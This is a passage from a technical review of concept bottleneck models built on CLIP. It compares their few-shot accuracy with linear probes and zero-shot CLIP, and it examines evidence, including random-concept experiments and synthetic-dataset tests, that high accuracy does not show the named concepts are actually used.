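| 1 | 51.69% | 63.35% | +11.66 |
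| 2 | 65.13% | 68.10% | +2.97 |
| 4 | 72.33% | 72.08% | −0.25 |
| 8 | 77.38% | 76.19% | −1.19 |
| 16 | 81.53% | 79.11% | −2.42 |
| All | 87.38% | 85.72% | −1.66 |

The probe overtakes LaBo between two and four images per class. Yang and colleagues report that LaBo is 1.5 points more accurate on average over the six training sizes, but that lead comes entirely from the result with one image per class. Over the other five sizes, the probe is half a point more accurate on average.

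The average hides large differences between datasets. The next table shows LaBo's lead over the probe in percentage points.

| Dataset | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +28.62 | +10.52 | +0.49 | −0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | +23.47 | +8.45 | +1.09 | −2.49 |
| Food | +22.66 | +8.71 | +1.47 | −1.25 |
| Human actions | +18.19 | +8.83 | +3.94 | −0.24 |
| Textures | +11.94 | +3.55 | +0.41 | −4.49 |
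| ImageNet | +8.84 | +1.72 | −1.86 | −2.48 |
| Birds (CUB) | +6.50 | +3.54 | −1.61 | −3.05 |
| Satellite scenes | +6.09 | −1.64 | −5.10 | −3.54 |
| Aircraft | +4.47 | +2.64 | −0.51 | −1.41 |
| Skin lesions | +3.49 | −10.15 | +1.39 | −5.97 |
| Flowers | −6.01 | −3.56 | −2.46 | −0.66 |

LaBo's advantage over the probe is largest on everyday objects, food and actions, which GPT-3 can describe well. With ten training images in total, LaBo reaches 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.4% for the probe. On flowers, the probe is more accurate at every training-set size. It identifies 88.1% of flowers when trained on one photograph of each species, so text descriptions can add little.

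The skin-lesion results are too noisy to interpret. 1-shot training uses only seven images, one per class, and the probe's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 44.5% when the images per class increase from two to four. Yang and colleagues give one figure per setting without a measure of spread, and a different random draw of training images might change which of the two models scores higher.

"Few-shot" describes only the training images. On the food dataset, 1-shot training uses 101 photographs, one per class, but Yang and colleagues also had 20,200 labelled validation photographs for choosing both models' settings. Someone with only one labelled image per class could not tune either model this way.

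### Where the advantage comes from

A probe learns about a class only from its training images. If its only photograph of a cardinal was taken in snow, it has no basis for giving the red feathers more weight than the white background. LaBo adds information from GPT-3, which can describe cardinals as red, and its final layer starts with larger weights on the phrases written for each class.

Before any training, LaBo therefore works much like zero-shot CLIP. As the section on the final layer showed, it initially picks the class whose own phrases have the highest total score. If x is the image vector and t₁ to t_k are the vectors of a class's phrases, that total is

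x · t₁ + … + x · t_k = x · (t₁ + … + t_k).

Before training, LaBo compares the image with one text vector per class, the sum of that class's phrase vectors. Zero-shot CLIP makes the same comparison using the vector of the class name. Training then adjusts LaBo's weights, and the initial weights matter less as the number of training images grows.

The ablations support this account. When Yang and colleagues replaced the language-based starting weights with random ones, accuracy fell most with the fewest training images. Removing the softmax from the final layer lowered the 1-shot average from 63.0% to 52.7%, a point above the probe. The softmax probably helps by limiting how far a few images can move the weights from their starting values.

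LaBo's accuracy also depends on the quality of the text. With phrases from the smallest GPT-3 instead of the largest, its lead over the probe on ImageNet with one image per class shrinks from almost nine points to less than one, and with two images per class the probe is more accurate.

A comparison on CUB suggests that text concepts alone are not enough. It uses the smaller ViT-B/32 and includes CompDL, an earlier design that trains a linear layer on CLIP's scores for human-written concepts.

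| Model | 1 image | 5 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDL | 13.6% | 33.2% | 52.6% |
| LaBo | 35.1% | 55.7% | 71.8% |
| Linear probe | 28.4% | 55.4% | 75.5% |

With one image per species, CompDL is less than half as accurate as the probe, although its concepts come from people. CompDL has to learn from the images which concepts belong to which species, whereas LaBo's initial weights already include that information. The two models also use different concepts, so the initial weights may not explain the whole difference in accuracy between them.

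### Classifiers that also know the class names

LaBo's advantage over the linear probe comes partly from extra information. GPT-3 receives the name of every class, while the probe receives only numbered labels. A black-box classifier could use the names too. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) notes that a linear probe's weights can start from the text vectors of the class names. LaBo could have been compared with a classifier that uses class names when it appeared, since *CLIP-Adapter* (2021) had already tested its few-shot method against both zero-shot CLIP and an ordinary probe.

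Yang and colleagues include one baseline that uses the class names, CoOp, which keeps the class name in CLIP's text prompt and replaces the words around it with trainable vectors. With 16 images per class and ViT-B/32, LaBo and CoOp both average 70.1% over five datasets, and the probe averages 72.2%. But LaBo has already lost its lead over the probe by 16 images per class, so this comparison doesn't cover the smaller training sets where LaBo does best.

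Results from another paper can fill the gap. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested many CLIP classifiers with the same ViT-L/14 and between 0 and 16 images per class. These four all use the class names:

- CoOp, here with 16 trainable vectors in the prompt.
- TaskRes, which keeps the class-name vectors fixed and learns a correction to them. It is close to a probe that starts from text.
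- Tip-Adapter-F, which combines the class-name scores with the image's similarity to the stored training images.
- CLIP-LoRA, their own method, which makes small changes to CLIP's two encoders. Unlike the others, it does not leave the backbone frozen.

Six of their datasets are also in LaBo's evaluation: ImageNet, aircraft, food, flowers, textures and human actions. The table gives averages over those six, calculated from the two papers' separate results.

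| Classifier | No images | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 53.1% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| LaBo | None | 63.1% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.3% | None | None | None |
| CoOp | None | 70.3% | 75.0% | 80.7% |
| TaskRes | None | 71.8% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | None | 72.3% | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| CLIP-LoRA | None | 73.9% | 78.4% | 83.5% |

This comparison is across two papers that used different randomly chosen training images, but the papers are unusually well matched. On the five datasets other than ImageNet, both follow CoOp's split into training and test images. The accuracies they report for CoOp on those datasets, with ViT-B/32 and 16 images per class, differ by at most half a percentage point.

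LaBo loses its lead in this comparison. With one image per class, it is about four points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP and seven to eleven points less accurate than the few-shot classifiers that use class names. It needs two images per class to pass zero-shot CLIP, at 67.8%. Tuning doesn't explain the deficit, because LaBo had full validation sets, while Zanella and Ben Ayed gave Tip-Adapter-F at most four validation images per class and used the same CLIP-LoRA settings throughout.

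LaBo is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and food, even with 16 training images per class. On ImageNet, CLIP reaches 72.9% using only the class names, while LaBo reaches 72.6%. On food, CLIP reaches 91.0% and LaBo 88.8%. On the other four datasets, LaBo with one image per class matches or beats zero-shot CLIP, with the largest gain, 4.6 points, on human actions.

Zanella and Ben Ayed do not test on CUB, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/32 reaches 51.8% on birds. With the same backbone, LaBo reaches 35.1% with one training image per species and 55.7% with five. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite an earlier edition of the bird dataset, so this comparison is less exact, but the gap of almost 17 points at one image per species is too large to dismiss for that reason.

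LaBo is at a disadvantage here because it removes class names from its phrases to avoid circular explanations. I think that is a good reason to accept lower accuracy. This disadvantage also means that the 1-shot result supports using text when images are scarce, but not the claim that concepts make a classifier more accurate than a black box with the same information.

All of these classifiers also benefit from CLIP's pretraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025), which compares 13 few-shot methods, points out that the details of CLIP's training data are unknown. CLIP may have seen many captioned photographs of a class before the few-shot experiment began.

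### Bottlenecks without labelled images

If class names alone can be so effective, a bottleneck might not need labelled images. Two recent designs start from zero-shot CLIP and try to express its predictions through concepts.

The zero-shot concept bottleneck model (Z-CBM) of Yamaguchi and colleagues retrieves phrases for each image from a large bank and uses sparse regression to keep some of them. The regression weights the phrases' text vectors so that their sum is as close as possible to the image vector. Z-CBM then compares this sum, instead of the image vector, with the text vector of each class name and predicts the closest class.

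If the sum of text vectors reproduced the image vector exactly, Z-CBM would make the same predictions as zero-shot CLIP. Z-CBM averaged 54.28% accuracy over 12 datasets with ViT-B/32, slightly above CLIP's 53.73%, which Yamaguchi and colleagues had not expected. Their explanation is that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in somewhat different regions of the shared space, so a sum of text vectors is closer to the class-name vectors than the original image vector is.

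Z-CBM's gain is small and does not hold for every backbone. On ImageNet, it gains 0.8 points with ViT-B/32 and 0.3 with ViT-L/14, but loses about half a point or more with two of the strongest models tested. The gain also depends on the size of the phrase bank. With about 4,000 phrases that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet, accuracy falls to 59.2%, below zero-shot CLIP's 61.9%.

One of the 12 baselines looks wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues report 24.5% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP on Caltech-101, a dataset of common objects, while Zanella and Ben Ayed report 91.1% with the same backbone. A mismatch between labels and class names could cause an error this large. Z-CBM scores a similar 25.4%, so the problem lowers both averages and probably has little effect on the comparison.

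Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, replace the regression for each image with one matrix, A, that serves all images. Their design, EZPC, multiplies both the image vector v and the class-name vector t by A, which gives each of them a score on every concept. The class score is the dot product of the two lists of concept scores,

(vA) · (tA) = v A Aᵀ tᵀ,

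where v and t are row vectors. Each concept's contribution is its score for the image multiplied by its score for the class, so the contributions add up exactly to the class score. If A Aᵀ were the identity matrix, EZPC would reproduce CLIP's scores.

The columns of A start as the text vectors of LF-CBM's concepts. Training then balances two losses. One keeps the columns close to those vectors, and the other, with weight λ, keeps the predicted class probabilities close to CLIP's. EZPC therefore needs training images but not their labels.

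Ozdemir and colleagues test it on new classes by training on 80% of each dataset's classes and holding out the rest. At test time, the model chooses among all the classes. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the training classes and the held-out classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. All four methods use CLIP's ResNet-50. SpLiCE is the sparse decomposition described in the section on choosing concepts.

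| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% |
| CUB | 47.4% | 46.5% | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 28.2% |

EZPC's accuracy is within about one percentage point of CLIP's on four datasets and five points lower on ImageNet. It also transfers to new datasets, reaching 46.1% on CUB after training only on ImageNet100, compared with 47.1% for CLIP.

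Z-CBM does much worse here than in its own paper. On birds, Yamaguchi and colleagues found it about as accurate as zero-shot CLIP, whereas Ozdemir and colleagues found it more than 28 points less accurate. The two papers used different backbones, and Ozdemir and colleagues kept Z-CBM's default settings, which may not suit a ResNet-50. Neither paper tests whether this explains the gap, so Z-CBM's small advantage over CLIP needs independent confirmation.

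The two papers' speed measurements also differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues report about 55 milliseconds per image, while Ozdemir and colleagues report 542 milliseconds on a newer graphics card. EZPC takes 5.9 milliseconds, almost the same as CLIP alone, because it adds only a matrix multiplication.

EZPC's accuracy depends on how closely its training follows CLIP, which is controlled by λ. On ImageNet100, the harmonic mean is 35.8% with λ = 0.01, 68.2% with λ = 1 and 69.2% with λ = 100. At λ = 100, however, unrelated concepts appear among those that contribute most to a prediction, so Ozdemir and colleagues use λ = 1 for most datasets.

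## Why high accuracy does not show that the named concepts are used

EZPC matched CLIP most closely at a setting where unrelated concepts appeared in its explanations. Other designs can also be accurate when their concept names are wrong, because the names play no part in the prediction once training is over. If someone swapped the names "a red head" and "four wheels" in a finished model, many explanations would become wrong, but every prediction would stay the same. High accuracy means that the concept scores contain information about the classes, but it doesn't show whether each score measures what its name describes.

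### Two linear layers make one

In most of the CLIP-based designs, the concept layer is a matrix W_c, like the final layer W_F. Leaving out constants, the class scores are

W_F (W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c) f(x).

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, like the matrix of a linear probe. LF-CBM standardises the concept scores between the two multiplications, but this only rescales and shifts them by constants.

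As an invented example, suppose a backbone has two features. A probe scores "cardinal" as 4 times the first feature and "car" as 4 times the second. A bottleneck for the same task has two concepts from Roman law, "magistrate" with the vector (1, 1) and "emperors" with the vector (1, −1). An image with the features (3, 1) scores 4 on "magistrate" and 2 on "emperors". If the final layer's weights are (2, 2) for "cardinal" and (2, −2) for "car", the class scores are 8 + 4 = 12 and 8 − 4 = 4. The probe gives the same two scores, and the models agree on every other image as well, because

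2(a + b) + 2(a − b) = 4a and 2(a + b) − 2(a − b) = 4b.

The bottleneck explains the cardinal's score as 8 from "magistrate" plus 4 from "emperors". The arithmetic is right, but the user learns nothing about the bird from it. Any two concept vectors that do not lie on one line could have produced the same score. More generally, concept vectors that span the feature space can reproduce any linear probe, and ordinary training can find the weights that do so even if no one intends it.

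Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. That conclusion is slightly too strong because, although two linear layers always collapse into one, the combined layer can match every linear probe only if the concept vectors span the embedding space.

### What limits the copying

A list with fewer concepts than features cannot span the feature space. Srivastava and colleagues calculated how much this matters when the entries of W_c are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For one class score w · f(x) of a probe, the best final layer on K random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

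λ_max (1 − K/d) ‖w‖²

when K is below the number of features d, and zero otherwise. Here λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The bound treats every direction as if it varied that much, so the real error can be far smaller. An error in the scores also changes a prediction only if it changes which class comes first.

Fewer concepts may be enough, because the feature vectors of real images seem to fill only a small part of the space. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if all feature vectors lie in a subspace with m dimensions, m random concept vectors almost surely suffice to recover them exactly. If vectors of 1,024 features varied in only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts would be enough. If the vectors lie on a curved surface, the number of random concepts needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension,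 but only with the logarithm of the number of features. The classifier may then need to be non-linear to use these concepts.

Limiting each class to a few concepts also makes it harder to copy the probe, but a trained concept layer can still do it. If the layer has one unit per class and its matrix equals the probe's, W_c = W, the final layer needs only one weight per class to match the probe exactly. The model would then have one effective concept per class, the lowest useful value, but its units would be class detectors labeled with concept names.

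A milder form of this happens in practice. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLG-CBM's detector labels leak class information into its concept scores. *Concept Flow Models* tested bottlenecks with random concepts on CIFAR-10 and found that a stronger sparsity penalty generally lowered their accuracy. But the penalty does not stop a class from using concepts that belong to other classes.

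LaBo also bans negative weights, but this does not by itself rule out any predictions, because predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. Rocchi and colleagues describe the non-negative combinations of a set of concept vectors as a cone. In the Roman-law example, the probe's vector for "car", (0, 4), lies outside the cone because it needs a weight of −2 on "emperors". Adding 2 to both classes' weights on "emperors" makes the weights (2, 4) and (2, 0), and the class scores 16 and 8. "Cardinal" still leads by 8, and no weight is negative. The same adjustment works for any number of classes and concepts.

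LaBo's softmax also appears to make each class's weights sum to 1. With only two concepts, this restriction would prevent the copy in the example. But if there are many more phrases than features, and the phrases point in enough different directions, the model could still rank the classes as a probe does, though with smaller differences between the scores.

### Accuracy with random concepts

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether high accuracy shows that a model uses its named concepts. They froze a concept layer with random weights and trained only the final layer. The table compares this model's accuracy with LF-CBM's, both at an average of five concepts per class and averaged over six limits on that number, from 5 to 30.

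| Backbone | Dataset | Random, 5 per class | LF-CBM, 5 per class | Random, average | LF-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 77.45% | 85.43% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 47.21% | 62.24% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 39.63% | 62.24% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 40.13% | 52.70% |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 73.44% | 69.11% |
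| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 61.97% | 67.92% |

LF-CBM's averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet on the CLIP backbone are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

With five concepts per class, LF-CBM is well ahead of the random layer on most rows, so its trained directions are more useful for classification than random ones. The gap narrows as the limit on concepts per class rises. On ImageNet with the ordinary ResNet-50, the random layer trails by 19 points at five concepts but by only six on average. On birds with the ResNet-18, the random layer is already ahead at five concepts, and its lead shrinks but does not disappear.

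Showing users only the top few concepts can leave out others that affect the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on bird classifiers by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, where both models had been trained without a limit on the number of concepts. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, but that model had already been trained to use five concepts per class, so there was almost nothing to delete.

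Schmalwasser and colleagues instead matched the total number of concepts. They replaced the concept vectors with random unit vectors and trained a linear final layer on top. On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. PCBM, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, with concepts from BRODEN, ConceptNet or GPT, were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random vectors. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CUB.

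In the table, LF-CBM's 27-point lead over random concepts on CIFAR-100 appears when each class can use only about five concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues set no such limit, so their result need not conflict with that lead. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random scores, and its error fell as the number of random concepts grew. This supports the explanation that a final layer with enough concepts can work with the original features, regardless of what the concepts mean.

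Tapli and colleagues ran a slightly different test with random strings and Roman-law terms, because they trained the concept layer to reproduce a vision-language model's scores for those texts. They generated 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 letters and took the legal terms from a Wikipedia page. Their linear bottlenecks still exceeded 85% accuracy. These bottlenecks used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, so 2,500 strings can span the feature space if their vectors differ enough.

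### A test on images with known concepts

A layer of random concepts can be accurate despite being meaningless. To test whether trained layers learn the right concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They classified images of single objects using a small frozen network that had been trained to identify objects in images containing several.

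One measure of class accuracy used an ordinary trained final layer, which can adapt to whatever the concept scores contain. The other used a fixed rule that gives the right class when the concepts are right. With this rule, guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

| Design | Source of concept training | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
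| PCBM | Labelled images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCBM | Labelled images from a different distribution | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| LF-CBM | True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| LF-CBM | CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| LF-CBM | Labels from DINOv3, a newer vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM | Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Class accuracy with a trained final layer is 99% or 100% in every row, so it cannot be used to tell good concept layers from bad ones. With CLIP labels, LF-CBM got only 56% of the concepts right but classified almost every image correctly. The final layer had evidently learned how each score related to the classes, whether or not the score matched the concept it was named after.

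Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a layer that nearly always predicts "absent" can be right most of the time. VLG-CBM's concept accuracy was 85%, but the fixed rule was barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO detected the concepts poorly.

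Predicting every concept correctly does not guarantee that the final layer uses only those concepts. The PCBM trained on task images made no concept errors, but by a separate measure, its trained final layer still used information beyond the intended concepts. Koh and colleagues had similarly argued that, for networks trained without concepts, accurately predicting a concept from a network's features is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting the network through that concept.

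Elements is an unusual test for CLIP and Grounding DINO because its images show geometric shapes on white backgrounds, while both models learned mostly from natural images. Their labels are probably better on ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that a model can fail in this way and still have high class accuracy, but it does not measure how common such failures are on CIFAR or ImageNet.

### Why some wrong labels do little harm

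LF-CBM learned the concepts well from labels with 25% random noise, yet it learned them badly from CLIP's labels. The reason is that errors matter most when they follow a pattern in the features. For an image x, let δ(x) be the label the concept layer receives minus the true label. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for the usual linear concept layers, training on the wrong labels gives the same solution as training on the right ones if the average of

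δ(x) f(x)

over all images is zero for every feature. The errors can then be large, as long as they are unrelated to the features.

Suppose a backbone has two features, one for boat shapes and one for water, each either 1 or −1. The labeller is supposed to mark boats with 1 and everything else with −1, but it also marks any image with water as a boat. The last column shows the scores of a linear unit fitted to these labels by least squares.

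| Image | True label | Label received | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Boat on land | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water without a boat | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

One label in four is wrong, and the learned score is 0.5 + 0.5 × boat + 0.5 × water, so the unit named "boat" responds as strongly to water as to boats. More images with the same kind of error would not correct this.

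If the labeller gets a quarter of the labels wrong at random, then with many images of each kind, the labels average 0.5 for images with boats and −0.5 for images without them, whether or not there is water. The learned score is therefore 0.5 × boat. These errors are related to the features, because a flipped label always moves away from the truth. They halve the score but do not make the unit respond to water, and a cut-off at zero still separates images with boats from those without.

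Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether errors in the labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlate with the backbone's features. On Elements, the correlations were statistically significant for all three. They found the same for the first 50 concepts on CUB, using the human attribute labels as the truth. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and they suggest preferring it on this criterion. But the VLG-CBM trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst under the fixed rule, so such small differences in correlation are a poor guide to which finished model will have the most meaningful concepts.

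### Concept images from another distribution

A PCBM can learn the wrong concept vector even when its example images are labelled correctly. In the Elements test, one PCBM learned its concepts from correctly labelled images that looked different from the task's images, such as abstract patterns. It recognised the concepts in 98% of cases on images like those it learned from, but in only 77% on the task's images. The vector for "striped" separates striped from plain examples in the images used to fit it, but it may pick out something else in images of single objects.

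The trained final layer again hid the problem by reaching 100% class accuracy, whereas accuracy fell to 21% under the fixed rule. The final layer had learned to classify from the faulty concept scores, so a user who corrected one might not get the intended effect.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to tell the concept images from the task images using the backbone's features. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the distance between the two collections as

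2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. On Elements, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the extra concept errors a PCBM made when it moved from one collection to another. Between CUB and BRODEN, the correlation was above 0.85. BRODEN is the source of PCBM's labelled concepts for CIFAR, so the check would be useful there. A large distance is only a warning, because two collections can differ in ways that do not affect a particular concept.

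### How much the bird attributes can explain

CUB's human concept labels allow another kind of check. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had marked for each photograph, without access to the image. The best one, a small neural network, identified the species in 37.5% of cases. Reported accuracies for common concept bottleneck models exceed 70%.

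The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the labels contain errors and a model's graded scores can contain legitimate visual detail that yes-or-no labels omit. LF-CBM also uses a different, longer list of bird concepts. But the gap is large enough to question where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

Saralajew and colleagues restricted the backbone so that each feature depended on only a small patch of the image. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. Much of the class information in the original scores had therefore come from features that combine evidence across larger areas. When trained on Koh's species-level labels, even the restricted models often used a bird's head as evidence for concepts about its body, wings or tail.

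These experiments used models trained on human concept labels, but there is similar evidence for label-free ones. Saralajew and colleagues cite a finding by Jeon and colleagues that the concept scores of label-free bottlenecks keep 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region is deleted from the image. If the score for "a red head" hardly changes when the head is deleted, it must depend mostly on something else.

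### Adding a non-linear concept layer

The choice of concepts does affect accuracy when the model includes the ReLU that Tapli and colleagues add to prevent this collapse. On ImageNet100, replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings lowered the non-linear model's accuracy by about 25 points but hardly changed the linear model's. Results with random strings also varied more between training runs.

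Part of the drop may come from the random list being smaller, with 2,500 concepts compared with 4,751 in the GPT-3 list for ImageNet100. The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are sensible, even with distillation.

A ReLU does not rule out the linear solution either, because any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). For z = −3, this is 0 − 3. A concept layer with two hidden units for each feature can therefore compute exactly what a linear concept layer computes. Whether it does so depends on training, which optimizes only the match between its outputs and the target scores.

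Better training could restore the accuracy lost with random strings. The target scores in this experiment come from dot products of SAIL's text and image vectors. If the concept layer reproduced these scores perfectly and the strings' vectors spanned SAIL's space, the final layer could match any linear probe on SAIL's image vectors. The 25-point drop therefore probably depends on how poorly the layer reproduces the scores of meaningless strings.

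The test also compares whole lists, so it does not show whether an individual score matches its name. A model whose "stripes" unit detects only zebras could still lose 25 points when random strings replace its list, because the strings produce less useful scores. The non-linear model in this experiment is one of the distilled models that Tapli and colleagues concede still need testing for leakage.
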